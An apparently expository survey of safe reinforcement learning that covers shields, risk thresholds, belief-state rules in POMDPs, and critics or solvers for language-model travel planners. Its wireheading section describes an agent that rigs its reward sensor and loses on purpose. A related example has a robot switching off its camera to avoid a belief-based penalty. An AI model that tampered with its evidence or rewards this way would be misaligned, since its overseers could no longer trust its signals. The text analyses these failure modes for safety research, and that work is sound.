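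Projection also hides information from the learner. In the example, any request to go more than 5 centimetres to the right has the same result, so the agent can't tell from the results whether 10 would be better than 15.

### How much a shield forbids

Even a shield designed to interfere as little as possible may block many safe actions if its model is imprecise, because it blocks every action that could lead to a violation according to that model. For example, if the model treats cells 2 and 3 of the icy corridor as a single place, the shield has to block moving left from both, so the robot can never go from cell 3 to cell 2, although that move is harmless.

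Small risks are a bigger problem for a strict shield. Suppose the ice carries the robot into cell 0 on only 4% of steps and otherwise lets it move as intended. The shield still bans the move from cell 2 to cell 1, and would do so even if the risk were one in a billion.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained only for reward reached the pit on 12.5% of runs, which already met a limit of 20%, but the strict shield permitted only 2% of its actions.

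### Shields that allow some risk

The usual remedy is to permit an action if its risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. Their shield permits the action if this is at most a chosen threshold. Unlike a strict shield, it needs to know the probabilities.

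With the milder ice, moving left from cell 2 has a 4% risk, because the robot might slide before it can get off the ice again. A shield with a 5% threshold permits the move every time, so a robot that keeps returning to cell 1 to collect parcels faces this risk on each visit. After 20 visits, the chance that it has gone over the edge is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%.

Pranger and Könighofer's shields limit the risk of each action, provided that the agent then behaves as safely as possible, but they don't limit the risk of a whole policy. Their claim that the shields provably enforce the threshold is therefore true only of individual actions. Heck and colleagues make the same criticism of similar shields.

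One solution is to track the cumulative risk. The robot's first visit to cell 1 uses 4 percentage points of its 5% allowance. Because the robot makes a second visit only if it survives the first, that visit would add 0.96 × 4 = 3.84 points, bringing the total to 7.84%. The shield therefore blocks the second visit, and the overall risk stays at 4%.

This works in the corridor but can fail when the robot's destination is random. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor A or floor B with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a short cut that always ends in a collision, and the owner allows up to a 50% chance of a collision. A policy that uses the short cut on only one floor complies, but one that uses it on both always ends in a collision. When the robot reaches floor A and heads for the short cut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on floor B. Blocking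 the robot may therefore interfere with a compliant policy, but permitting the short cut on both floors allows a policy that always collides.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is an environment with only five states where no shield can keep every policy within the limit without blocking some compliant policies. The running account, one of the shields they propose, never blocks a compliant policy but can let other policies exceed the limit, as in the lift example. Their other shields always enforce the limit but block some compliant policies. One of these starts as a strict shield. After each run, it permits the actions it blocked if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. In the lift example, it eventually permits the short cut on whichever floor the robot first tried to use it.

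They tested several shields on a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, with a limit of 5% on the probability of a violation. These are the results for an agent trained only for reward:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Strict | 0% | 77% |
| Risk threshold for each action | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built up from earlier runs | 4.7% | 84% |

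The threshold shield never intervened, even though the agent's violation rate was almost ten times the limit. The shield that learned from earlier runs kept violations within the limit and permitted a somewhat larger share of actions than the strict shield. That share is only a rough guide to performance, because blocking one crucial action can reduce reward more than blocking many trivial ones.

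### When no permitted action is left

If the robot starts on the original ice in cell 1, neither move complies. The proofs for a strict shield assume the agent starts in one of the cells the calculation kept. Pranger and Könighofer's shield handles other starting points by permitting the least risky actions available, which limits the risk but no longer enforces the threshold.

An owner can at least discover this kind of problem in advance. If the calculation removes the starting cell, no policy can guarantee compliance in that model, and the owner has to change the rule or the building. With a learner that uses multipliers, the warning is a penalty that keeps rising, which is less useful because it could also mean the learner hasn't found a compliant policy yet.

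A more common problem is that the only compliant policies are useless. If the owner of the delivery robot demands zero collisions, a strict shield blocks both the long route and the short one, because both carry some risk. The robot can then comply only by staying where it is. No shield can remove the conflict between making deliveries and avoiding all risk, so the owner has to decide how much risk to accept.

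### When the model is wrong

Suppose the ice spreads to cell 2, but nobody updates the model. The shield still permits the robot to move from cell 3 to cell 2, where it slides to cell 1 and then over the edge. A better reward or more training would not have helped.

Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to know which actions are safe. They add that the model can be rough as long as it includes everything that might happen. It can also omit anything irrelevant to the requirement, so a shield for the loading dock doesn't need to track parcels. Omitting irrelevant details matters in practice because Pranger and Könighofer's software must list every state in the model, which limits it to small problems.

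A cautious owner could treat every cell near the ice as possibly icy. If cell 2 were treated this way, the shield would ban the move from cell 3 to cell 2, and the robot could use one fewer cell. Each further precaution makes the shield more restrictive.

The owner should also decide what happens when the robot observes something that the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any such event as a win for the agent, because the guarantee applies only to environments that fit the model, so the shield permits every action from then on. This is logically consistent, but a robot that has just slid on a floor that the model treats as dry should probably stop and call for help.

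Several recent methods learn the model from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its shield on a learned MDP, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for errors in the learned probabilities. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a set of states already accepted as safe and tries to enlarge it as the agent gathers experience. It proposes a larger set from one part of the data and certifies it on another, much as a Seldonian algorithm holds back data for its final test. The shield uses the larger set only if it is certified.

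Data can support a limit on risk more easily than an absolute ban. If the robot has crossed a patch of floor 100 times without slipping, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on its chance of slipping there. A shield that allows some risk could use that figure. But no number of clean crossings shows that a slip is impossible, so an owner who wants a strict shield needs some other reason to believe the robot can't slip there, such as a heated floor that can't freeze.

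## How can rules be guaranteed when the agent cannot see the true state?

A shield for the icy corridor lets the robot move left from cell 3 but not from cell 2, so the robot has to know which cell it is in. With a noisy position sensor, it may be fairly confident, but not certain, that it is in cell 3. The owner's rule is about the corridor, but the robot can act only on its belief state, the probabilities it gives to the situations it may be in. A rule such as "repair the ship if it is broken" doesn't specify how sure an agent must be before it acts, so somebody has to decide that.

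### Rewarding an agent for its beliefs

One option is to make the reward depend on the agent's belief. Suppose the delivery robot pays a penalty whenever it enters the corridor while believing there is more than a 20% chance that a person is there. It starts each trip with a belief of 15%, and its camera is right 90% of the time. With the camera on, it detects a person on 22% of trips, and its belief rises to 61%. On the other 78%, its belief falls to 2%. If it takes the detour after every detection, it enters an occupied corridor on only 1.5% of trips.

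With the camera off, however, the belief stays at 15%, so the robot can take the corridor every time without incurring the penalty. It earns more reward this way, but it enters an occupied corridor on 15% of trips. Its belief is still accurate. A correct reasoner can't expect evidence to lower its belief on average, and here 0.22 × 61% + 0.78 × 2% comes to 15%. But because the penalty applies only when the belief is above a threshold, the robot earns more by leaving the camera off.

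Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more drastic problem, in which an agent tampers with its evidence. In their example, a chess-playing agent learns what its designers want from a reward signal. It assigns a probability of 2/3 that they value a loss at −1 and 1/3 that they value it at 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The expected value of a loss is therefore −1/3, so the agent should avoid losing.

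Now suppose the agent can also set its sensor to report a reward of 1 whatever happens, and still treats the report as genuine. A genuine reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if the designers want the agent to lose, so the agent expects to become certain that they do if it tampers with the sensor and loses. It uses that future belief to evaluate losing, which gives losing a value of 1. The agent therefore prefers to tamper with the sensor and lose.

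Everitt and Hutter's remedy restricts the agent's actions. The agent can calculate the probability of a reward $r$ in a state $s$ in two ways, from its model of its own sensors, $B(r \mid s)$, and from its beliefs about what the designers want, $C(r \mid s)$. It may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state the action could lead to. Fixing the sensor fails this test, because the agent's model of its sensors makes a reward of 1 certain while its beliefs about the designers give it a probability of 1/3. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent limited to the remaining actions judges each one by its current beliefs about the designers' wishes, so it gains nothing by steering those beliefs. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor. The restricted agent usually had only honest states to choose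 from. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, cite this result as a reason not to reward beliefs in a POMDP. This extends the result slightly, since the chess agent tampers with evidence about its designers' wishes rather than about where things are. The example of the robot that switches off its camera suggests that the worry applies to both kinds of evidence.

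### Rules with thresholds left open

Bramblett and Srivastava keep beliefs out of the reward. Their agent pays 1 for every step until it reaches a goal in the real world, or until it runs out of steps at a fixed horizon $H$. Beliefs appear only in rules that dictate its actions. A rule's condition is a belief-state query (BSQ), which tests whether the agent's belief in some statement $\varphi$ passes a threshold $\Theta$:

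$$\Pr[\varphi]_b > \Theta.$$

Here $b$ is the current belief state. A condition may join several queries with "and" or "or". Exactly one rule must apply to each belief, which a chain of "if", "else if" and "else" ensures. The user writes the rules, and the planner chooses the thresholds.

Their running example, Spaceship Repair, concerns a robot that has lost contact with its ship. Either of them may be broken. The robot gets a noisy reading about each on every step, and it has to reach the repair station for something that really is broken. Every repair risks causing new faults, and the user would rather take that risk with the robot than with the ship. The rules are:

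1. If $\Pr[\text{robot broken}]_b > \Theta_1$, head for the robot's repair station.
2. Otherwise, if $\Pr[\text{ship broken}]_b > \Theta_2$, head for the ship's.
3. Otherwise, wait.

A run complies if one pair of thresholds, fixed for the whole run, would have produced all its actions. This rules out some behaviour even though the user never said what counts as "high". Suppose the robot initially believes there is a 50% chance that it is broken, and its fault sensor is right 60% of the time. If it starts by heading for its own station, $\Theta_1$ must be below 50%. Suppose the sensor then reads "broken", which raises the belief to 60%. If the robot now turns towards the ship, $\Theta_1$ must be at least 60%. No value of $\Theta_1$ meets both conditions, so the run breaks the rules.

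### Why only finitely many thresholds matter

In this problem the belief depends only on $d$, the number of "broken" readings minus the number of "not broken" readings. For a sensor that is right with probability $p$, it is

$$\Pr[\text{robot broken}] = \frac{p^d}{p^d + (1-p)^d}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, the possible beliefs near the starting point are:

| $d$ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
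| Belief | 16.5% | 22.9% | 30.8% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% | 83.5% |

Changing $\Theta_1$ from 0.61 to 0.68 makes no difference, because the robot's belief never lies between those values. With 12 steps, the robot makes its last choice after 11 readings, so $d$ has at most 23 values, which divide the possible thresholds into at most 24 ranges. Two thresholds therefore give at most $24 \times 24 = 576$ combinations of ranges that could produce different behaviour.

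Bramblett and Srivastava prove a general version of this using a strategy tree. Its branches alternate between the rules the agent might apply and the observations it might then receive, and each leaf is one complete run. A braid is the set of leaves that can occur under a given choice of thresholds. Because fixed thresholds select only one rule for each belief, a braid can contain runs that first differ in an observation, but not runs in which the agent applied different rules to the same belief.

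Combining the inequalities along a leaf's path gives the thresholds for which that leaf is possible. If no thresholds satisfy all the inequalities, as in the run that turned away at 60%, the leaf breaks the rules and the planner can drop it. In Spaceship Repair, this removes a third of the leaves when the robot has two steps, and a larger share when it has more.

No braid can be part of a larger one. Removing a run from a braid requires changing the thresholds so that a different rule applies somewhere along the run, and that rule brings in other runs. Different braids therefore occupy separate regions of threshold space. The agent behaves identically within each region, so the expected cost is piecewise constant, with a finite number of pieces when the horizon is finite.

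The cost function isn't always convex, though. Bramblett and Srivastava mapped the cost of 251,001 pairs of thresholds for a robot that is five steps from each station and has 12 steps in all. The cost has two local minima, one where $\Theta_1$ is at most about 0.16 and another where $\Theta_1$ is at least about 0.83 and $\Theta_2$ is at most about 0.1. The thresholds in between do worse. A method that improves the thresholds by small changes may settle in the wrong minimum, or reach a flat piece where small changes don't show which direction lowers the cost.

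### Partition Refinement Search

Their algorithm, Partition Refinement Search, looks for the best region without listing them all beforehand. It starts with one region that contains every possible combination of thresholds, then repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. Select a region, usually a promising one but sometimes another, so that no region is ruled out for good.
2. Draw thresholds at random from the region.
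3. Simulate one run with those thresholds and record its cost.
4. Work out which thresholds in the region could have produced that run, and split the region along that boundary.
5. Add the run to the cost estimate of the part where it can happen. The other part keeps the old estimate.
6. Update the record of the region with the lowest estimated cost.

Suppose the robot's station is three steps away and the algorithm draws $\Theta_1 = 0.3$. In the simulated run, the robot sets off at 50%, continues at 40% after a "not broken" reading and again at 30.8%, and arrives. Any $\Theta_1$ below 0.308 would have given the same run. The algorithm therefore splits the range from 0 to 1 at 0.308 and counts the run only towards the lower part.

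The convergence theorem guarantees that the probability of returning the optimal region approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. The tree has finitely many leaves and the algorithm has some chance of sampling each of them, so it eventually finds every boundary, and its cost estimates approach the true values. The theorem does not bound how far the answer may be from optimal after a given running time.

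Every combination of thresholds gives a policy that follows the rules, so if the owner stops the algorithm early, the robot will be slower but will still comply. A multiplier method doesn't guarantee compliance if stopped early.

### Four test problems

Bramblett and Srivastava tested the algorithm on a modified Spaceship Repair and three larger problems, each with a horizon of 100 steps:

- In Lane Merger, a car must change lanes before its own lane ends, without knowing where another car is. It merges if that is probably safe, slows down if the other car is probably close, and otherwise keeps going.
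- In Graph Rock Sample, a rover must bring back a safe rock of each type where one exists, and sampling a bad rock destroys it. It samples rocks that are probably safe, scans less certain ones and leaves when none are worth the trouble.
- In Store Visit, a robot in a city must visit a bank and then a shop while avoiding dangerous places. It scans its surroundings if it is too unsure where it is.

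They compared the search with two standard optimisers, Nelder–Mead and particle swarm, which tuned the thresholds of the same rules, and with thresholds drawn at random. These are the average cost in steps and the share of runs that reached the goal. The search and the two optimisers had equal time, between 30 seconds and five minutes depending on the problem:

| Problem | Partition search | Nelder–Mead | Particle swarm | Random thresholds |
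|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane Merger | 4.4 (99.6%) | 4.9 (98.9%) | 4.9 (99.0%) | 22.1 (86.9%) |
| Graph Rock Sample | 18.2 (96.0%) | 19.6 (94.0%) | 21.1 (91.3%) | 60.9 (41.3%) |
| Spaceship Repair | 8.5 (49.8%) | 8.8 (52.7%) | 8.7 (52.0%) | 10.0 (48.1%) |
| Store Visit | 19.8 (95.6%) | 22.4 (92.4%) | 19.0 (96.6%) | 56.6 (49.8%) |

Every policy in the table complies with its rules, including the random ones, but following the rules is not enough to make an agent useful. On the three larger problems, random thresholds led to costs 5.0, 3.3 and 2.9 times as high as the thresholds from the search. Bramblett and Srivastava write that the cost more than tripled on all three, which slightly overstates the result for Store Visit. The search's advantage over the two optimisers is much smaller, and particle swarm did slightly better than the search on Store Visit, although by less than the typical variation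 between repeated trials.

They also ran two planners without any rules. SARSOP, the planner that bounded the drone's chance of escaping detection, failed to produce a policy. DESPOT, which plans as it goes by sampling possible futures, could not run on Lane Merger and reached the goal in only 0.5% of runs on Graph Rock Sample. On versions of Spaceship Repair and Store Visit, its costs were 20.0% and 13.3% lower than those of the compliant policies, but only 7.3% of its runs complied on Spaceship Repair and none did on Store Visit.

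The compliance test was lenient, because a run passed if any thresholds could have produced it. Even so, the result is only weak evidence against DESPOT, which had not been given the rules and failed a whole run for a single departure from them. The comparison is more useful as an estimate of how much the rules raise the robot's cost. A 20.0% lower cost for DESPOT means a 25% higher cost for the compliant robot, and on Store Visit the increase is about 15%. An owner might accept that increase for Store Visit's rules, but Spaceship Repair's rules turn out to bring very little benefit.

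### The price of a failed run

In Spaceship Repair the two optimisers had higher costs than the search but also reached the goal more often. To see why, we have to know how the cost treats a run that never reaches the goal. The formula in the paper is

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{H} t \cdot \Pr(\text{the agent first reaches the goal at step } t).$$

Under this formula a failed run adds nothing to the cost, so a policy that reached the goal once in a thousand runs would have a cost close to zero and beat every policy that usually succeeds. The reported results can't come from this formula. With a horizon of 12 steps and a success rate of 49.8%, the cost could be at most 12 × 0.498 = 5.98, but the paper's table gives 8.52. The experiments evidently counted a failed run as 12 steps, which fits the paper's remark that the highest possible cost equals the horizon.

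Under the winning policy, the robot probably walks straight to the ship's station and ignores its sensors. In the tested version, the ship's station is five steps away and the robot's is seven, so a robot that did this would succeed half the time, at an average cost of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5. Both figures match the reported ones almost exactly. The policies from the two optimisers seem to spend a little longer gathering evidence, so they succeed more often but arrive later.

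On the averages in the table, the optimisers' policies are better only if a failed repair is as bad as about 22 steps or more. Bramblett and Srivastava say their method avoids reward engineering. It does avoid setting a penalty for breaking the rules, but the horizon still acts as a penalty for failing, and here that penalty decided the result. Their text reports larger gaps than the table, with the optimisers' costs 7.73% higher and their success rates 18.31% higher, perhaps because it describes longer runs.

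### Keeping a rule in letter only

The robot needs suitable thresholds for a "high" likelihood if it is to walk straight to the ship whatever its sensors read. In this version, its sensor for its own faults is right 75% of the time, so four "broken" readings before its last move would make it 98.8% sure that it is broken. To keep walking, it needs a threshold above that for its own faults. Its sensor for the ship is right only 55% of the time, so four "not broken" readings would still leave a belief of 31% that the ship is broken, and the threshold for the ship must be low enough to count that as high. If the search found this policy, the robot always goes to repair the ship and provably complies, even though the user said they would rather risk repairing the robot.

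The mapped version has the same problem in reverse. With $\Theta_1$ at 0.16, the robot always reaches its own station, because its belief that something is wrong can't fall below 16.5% before it arrives. It goes to repair itself even when it is 83.5% sure that nothing is wrong. The guarantee only requires "high" to have a consistent meaning, so the planner picks whichever meaning gets it to the goal soonest.

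One remedy is to let the user limit the thresholds. Bramblett and Srivastava's algorithm starts with every possible value, but it could start with a smaller region. A limit only removes part of the map, so the remaining pieces are still flat and finite in number, and the search should still converge.

The user would have to limit every threshold. If they required only that $\Theta_1$ be at least 0.7, the planner could move to the other minimum, where a 10% chance that the ship is broken may count as high. With both thresholds at 0.7 or more, the mapped robot has to wait until it has three more "broken" than "not broken" readings about itself, or one more about the ship.

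Limits can also show that a requirement is unrealistic. In the tested version, which has a 55% sensor, the agent needs at least 11 readings to be 90% sure that the ship is broken. That leaves no time for a five-step walk within 12 steps, so the user would have to accept more doubt, allow more time or buy a better sensor.

A threshold on the agent's belief can also limit how often it is wrong about the true state. If the delivery robot enters the corridor only when it is at least 95% sure that nobody is there, and its beliefs are correct, then a person is there on at most 5% of the trips on which it enters. This limit can fail when the beliefs are incorrect. If the model treats a sensor as 75% accurate when it is right only 55% of the time, two "broken" readings produce a belief of 90% when the evidence justifies only 60%. The agent still follows its rules exactly, but the threshold no longer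 limits errors as intended.

Bramblett and Srivastava acknowledge that if the formal goal of Graph Rock Sample didn't require any rocks, the planner would set the thresholds so that the agent never scanned or sampled one and drove straight to the exit. They add that subtler mismatches between goal and rules may be hard to spot, and that users need help writing their requirements. They also limit the rules to a single action for each belief, with no reference to past events, but expect the theorems to hold if memory is added. Larger problems would need approximate beliefs.

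### Fitting thresholds to past behaviour

An earlier method lets an expert limit the thresholds. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) adds rules to POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures from a random sample of states. These sampled states, known as particles, approximate the exact belief. POMCP never produces a complete policy, so there is no policy to check before the agent starts.

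The expert writes a template such as "open the right-hand door when the probability that the treasure is there is at least $x$", and may add a hard requirement such as $x > 0.9$. A solver then chooses values for parameters such as $x$ that agree with as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible while meeting every hard requirement. While the agent runs, the shield removes any action whose rule fails under the current belief, and the planner chooses among the rest. If no actions are left, the agent takes a safe default action.

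They tested this on Tiger, a standard problem with treasure behind one door and a tiger behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and is right 85% of the time. After one reading the agent is 85% sure where the treasure is, and opening the likelier door would lose 6.5 on average. After two matching readings it is 97% sure and would gain 6.7 on average. Requiring the agent to be more than 90% sure before opening a door therefore makes it wait for a second matching reading, as the best policy does.

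Mazzi and colleagues deliberately gave the planner a wrong setting, so that it sometimes stopped exploring its options too early. With the worst setting, its average return fell from 3.70 to −4.17. The shield restored it to 3.70 by changing 647 decisions over 1,000 runs, although the solver had learned the thresholds from the faulty planner's behaviour. The expert's 90% requirement and the solver's tolerance of some bad examples help to explain why the shield still worked.

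A second test, with a robot that chooses its speed along a cluttered path, was less favourable. The shield covered only the highest speed. It helped under most settings, but under the worst one the improvement was not statistically significant, because the planner also made many mistakes at lower speeds. The rule allowed high speed under any of three conditions, and the expert's 90% limit applied to only one. The robot could therefore drive fast by meeting either of the other two, whose thresholds came entirely from past behaviour.

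The shield is also designed to accept a belief that doesn't satisfy a rule if it is close enough to one that does, so a 5% limit on collision risk might admit 5.2% but not 40%. Mazzi and colleagues measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common, and they accept distances below 0.10. With two possible states, this tolerance allows a belief of just over 80% to pass a rule that requires 90%. An expert who needs a firm 90% would have to switch the tolerance off or set the threshold higher.

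### Shields over everything that might be true

Some requirements concern the true state, and meeting them with high probability is not enough. For example, the robot must not go over the edge of the loading dock, however unlikely it thought that was. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields for such rules. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the agent could be in, and permits an action only if the agent can still comply from every belief support that may result.

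Suppose the robot in the icy corridor knows only that it is in cell 2 or cell 3. Moving left might take it to cell 1 and then over the edge, so the shield only lets it move right. The robot is then in cell 3 or 4 and may move left again.

As with the strict shields for agents that see the state, the model must list the possible transitions but doesn't need their probabilities. Whether an agent can be certain of complying depends only on the support of its belief, which is the set of states it might be in. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the guarantee still holds if the model includes some transitions that never happen.

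A shield that only forbids states may eventually block every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the agent can still reach a goal with probability 1, which keeps it out of dead ends. The shield can't make the agent go to the goal, but they prove that the agent eventually gets there if it keeps trying every permitted action in every situation it keeps returning to. They give no limit on the number of steps. An agent that always takes its preferred action doesn't meet this condition and could circle forever.

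In experiments by Carr and colleagues, agents without a shield made unsafe choices during training and sometimes afterwards, even when they received the list of possible states as an extra input. The researchers report that agents trained with a shield stayed safe after it was gradually removed. This result applies only to the agents they tested, because the proof no longer holds once the shield is gone.

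The main practical obstacle is the number of supports, since twenty possible cells give about a million sets of cells. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) introduces the method that Carr and colleagues use to compute these shields and reports that it can handle problems with billions of supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to limit the size of the sets.

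*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines this kind of shield with POMCP. It also splits a large model into parts, such as the rooms of a building. In the paper's example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. After its first move east, it may be in the second or third column, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. The unshielded planner moved east again and collided. The shield removes that option because it could take the robot from the third column into the obstacle.

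The shield can check only the agent's next real action, as in Mazzi and colleagues' work, or it can also check every action in the simulated futures. Sheng and colleagues found that the agent generally earned more reward when the shield checked the simulated actions too. Without those checks, the planner may value an action for later rewards that depend on moves the shield will block.

Both versions check a sample of particles instead of the full set of possible states. A state with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independently drawn particles, and the shield can't account for a state missing from the sample. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this for the simpler check but say that a large enough sample can make the policy safe. The thorough check seems to have the same problem, though they describe it as safe without that qualification. Tracking the exact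 support alongside the particles, as Carr and colleagues do, would solve this where the support is small enough to compute.

The three kinds of rule compare as follows:

| Method | What sets the thresholds | What it needs | What holds in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-state query policy | A search for the lowest cost | A model with probabilities | Every action follows the rules for one fixed set of thresholds |
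| Rule-based shield | A fit to past decisions, within the expert's limits | A simulator and recorded runs | Apart from the default action, actions with a rule occur only at beliefs that satisfy it or come close |
| Shield on possible states | Nothing, as it has no thresholds | A list of what can happen | The agent never enters a forbidden state |

The last guarantee is the strongest, but many problems rule it out. In Tiger, the tiger could still be behind either door after any number of readings, so a shield that forbids any chance of meeting it would keep both doors shut forever. In Spaceship Repair, a rule against repairing anything that works would likewise block every repair, because neither sensor can ever confirm or exclude a fault. Shields on possible states suit hazards that the robot's observations can rule out completely, such as a dock edge behind a barrier that it can detect without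 error. For other hazards, the owner has to accept some doubt and should state how much is acceptable instead of leaving the planner to choose.

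## Do these guarantees carry over to agents that plan with language models?

A person who uses a language model as a planning agent usually states the requirement in a sentence, not as a formula or a list of forbidden states. The model replies with text, and software turns some of it into tool calls, such as a flight search, a payment or a computer command.

Nobody has a reliable model of this kind of environment, because nobody can list everything that might happen on the web or in a company's computer systems. The policy is also a very large network whose action depends on all the text it has received so far. COOL-MC could look up a policy's action in every reachable situation, but there are far too many situations to do that here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token messages.

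A requirement can go wrong in three places. The person's statement may not express what they want, the formal version may not match the statement, and the agent's behaviour may not comply with the formal version. Proofs and shields address only the last of these problems, and they need a model of the environment. Researchers have tried several ways of combining language models with formal checks that need less than such a model.

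### Proposing a plan and checking it

Suppose a couple asks an agent: "Plan a three-day trip to Chicago for the two of us by train, for at most $1,400, with a quiet hotel." *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes an arrangement in which a language model guesses plans and external critics, which may be programs or people, check them. For the couple, it could work like this:

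1. The model writes a plan with train tickets at \$90 per person each way, two nights in a hotel at \$320 a night, meals at \$60 per person per day, and \$80 for museums.
2. The model puts the plan into a fixed format that the critics can read.
3. The budget critic adds 360 + 640 + 360 + 80 = 1,440 and rejects the plan for being $40 over the limit.
4. The model receives this criticism and tries again with a hotel at \$290 a night. The total is now \$1,380, which the critic accepts.
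5. The agent books the trip once every critic has accepted the plan.

A critic is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks its requirement. A sound budget critic never accepts a plan over $1,400, however badly the model plans. In Jansen's method for controllers, a neural network similarly proposes a candidate and a model checker tests it. In both cases the guarantee comes entirely from the checker, which is the main argument of *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024).

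This closes the gap between the formal version and the plan, as long as the critic works from correct facts. The critic has to look up the hotel price, because its total is unreliable if the model can invent one. The model may also make a mistake when putting the plan into the fixed format. If it records \$320 as the price of the whole stay, the total comes to \$1,120 and the critic accepts a plan that costs \$1,440. Even a correct plan can fail if the price rises before the agent books.

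The couple also depends on the critic's programmer. If the programmer counted meals for only one traveller, the critic would add \$180 instead of \$360 and accept the original plan, miscalculating its total cost as \$1,260. But every traveller uses the same critic, so the programmer can test it thoroughly and needs to fix such a mistake only once.

No program can check whether the hotel is quiet in the sense the couple has in mind. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* warns that because tasks that rest on tacit knowledge have no sound verifier, it is easy to assume wrongly that a language model is as good a critic as any other. If the agent uses a second model to assess the noise, the result may be useful, but the guarantee still covers only the budget and the train.

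LLM-Modulo also uses the language model to help users complete vague requests. For example, it might prompt the couple to specify whether the $1,400 includes meals. Its questions can bring the stated request closer to what the users want, but nothing guarantees that they cover the right things.

### How often the plans pass

TravelPlanner, a benchmark introduced in 2024, tests agents on requests like the couple's. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) lists its 13 constraints. Eight are matters of common sense, such as not repeating places, and five are hard constraints, such as the budget and the hotel's room rules. A plan passes only if it meets all 13, and it automatically fails the hard constraints if it contains information that isn't in the benchmark's database.

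Scores have risen a good deal, but the agents are still far from reliable. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) tested two models with ReAct, a simple method that alternates between reasoning and acting. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, succeeded on 4.5% of requests, and the newer DeepSeek-v4-flash succeeded on 15.3%. MemP, the best of the five existing methods the paper ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash, reached 51.5%.

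These rates are much lower than the share of individual constraints that the plans meet. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, ReAct satisfied 81.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 19.1% of its plans satisfied all of them. That is close to the 19.7% ($0.816^8$) we would expect if each of the eight constraints failed independently. MemP satisfied only slightly more of the individual constraints (82.8%), but 55.5% of its plans satisfied all of them, so its failures must be concentrated in fewer plans. Travellers care about the share of plans that satisfy every constraint, because a trip that meets seven of the eight is still non-compliant.

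Requests with more constraints are harder. On the 22% of TravelPlanner requests with at least five active constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* reports a pass rate of 2.1% for ReAct and 36.8% for its own method, which divides the planning among several agents.

A sound checker would turn most of these failures into delays or refusals. If an agent could make ten independent attempts at a request, it would find an acceptable plan 81% of the time if each attempt had a 15.3% chance of passing, but only 19% of the time if each had a 2.1% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails on a request once will probably fail on it again, although the critics' feedback helps.

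*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) moves the checks into planning by turning each TravelPlanner constraint into a separate condition that the agent must certify before the plan advances. Checking early keeps the agent from building a whole itinerary around a forbidden flight. Budgets are harder to check early because a partial plan can be under the limit but impossible to complete within it.

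### Translating the request for a solver

Another arrangement gives the search to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formal constraints. The language model only translates. For the couple's trip, it would write the budget as

$$4 \cdot 90 + 2h + 6 \cdot 60 + 80 \le 1400,$$

where $h$ is the hotel's price per night, which means that $h$ can be at most 300. If the available hotels cost \$290, \$320 and \$390, the solver picks the one at \$290, and the agent books it.

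A solver that searches every combination can also show that a request is impossible. With a budget of \$1,300, it would report that no plan exists, because the cheapest one costs \$1,380. An agent that proposes plans and checks them would keep getting rejections, and the couple couldn't tell whether the budget was too low or the model had failed to find a plan that fit it.

The solver ensures that the plan satisfies the formal constraints, but the model has to translate the stated constraints again for every request, and each translation may contain a mistake. Suppose the model counts train tickets for only one of the two travellers and writes $2 \cdot 90$ instead of $4 \cdot 90$. The limit on $h$ rises to 390. If the solver's goal is the most comfortable hotel, it chooses the one at \$390. The plan provably satisfies the constraint that the model wrote, but the trip actually costs \$1,580.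 The fixed budget critic would catch this mistake, so it makes sense to run it on the solver's plans too.

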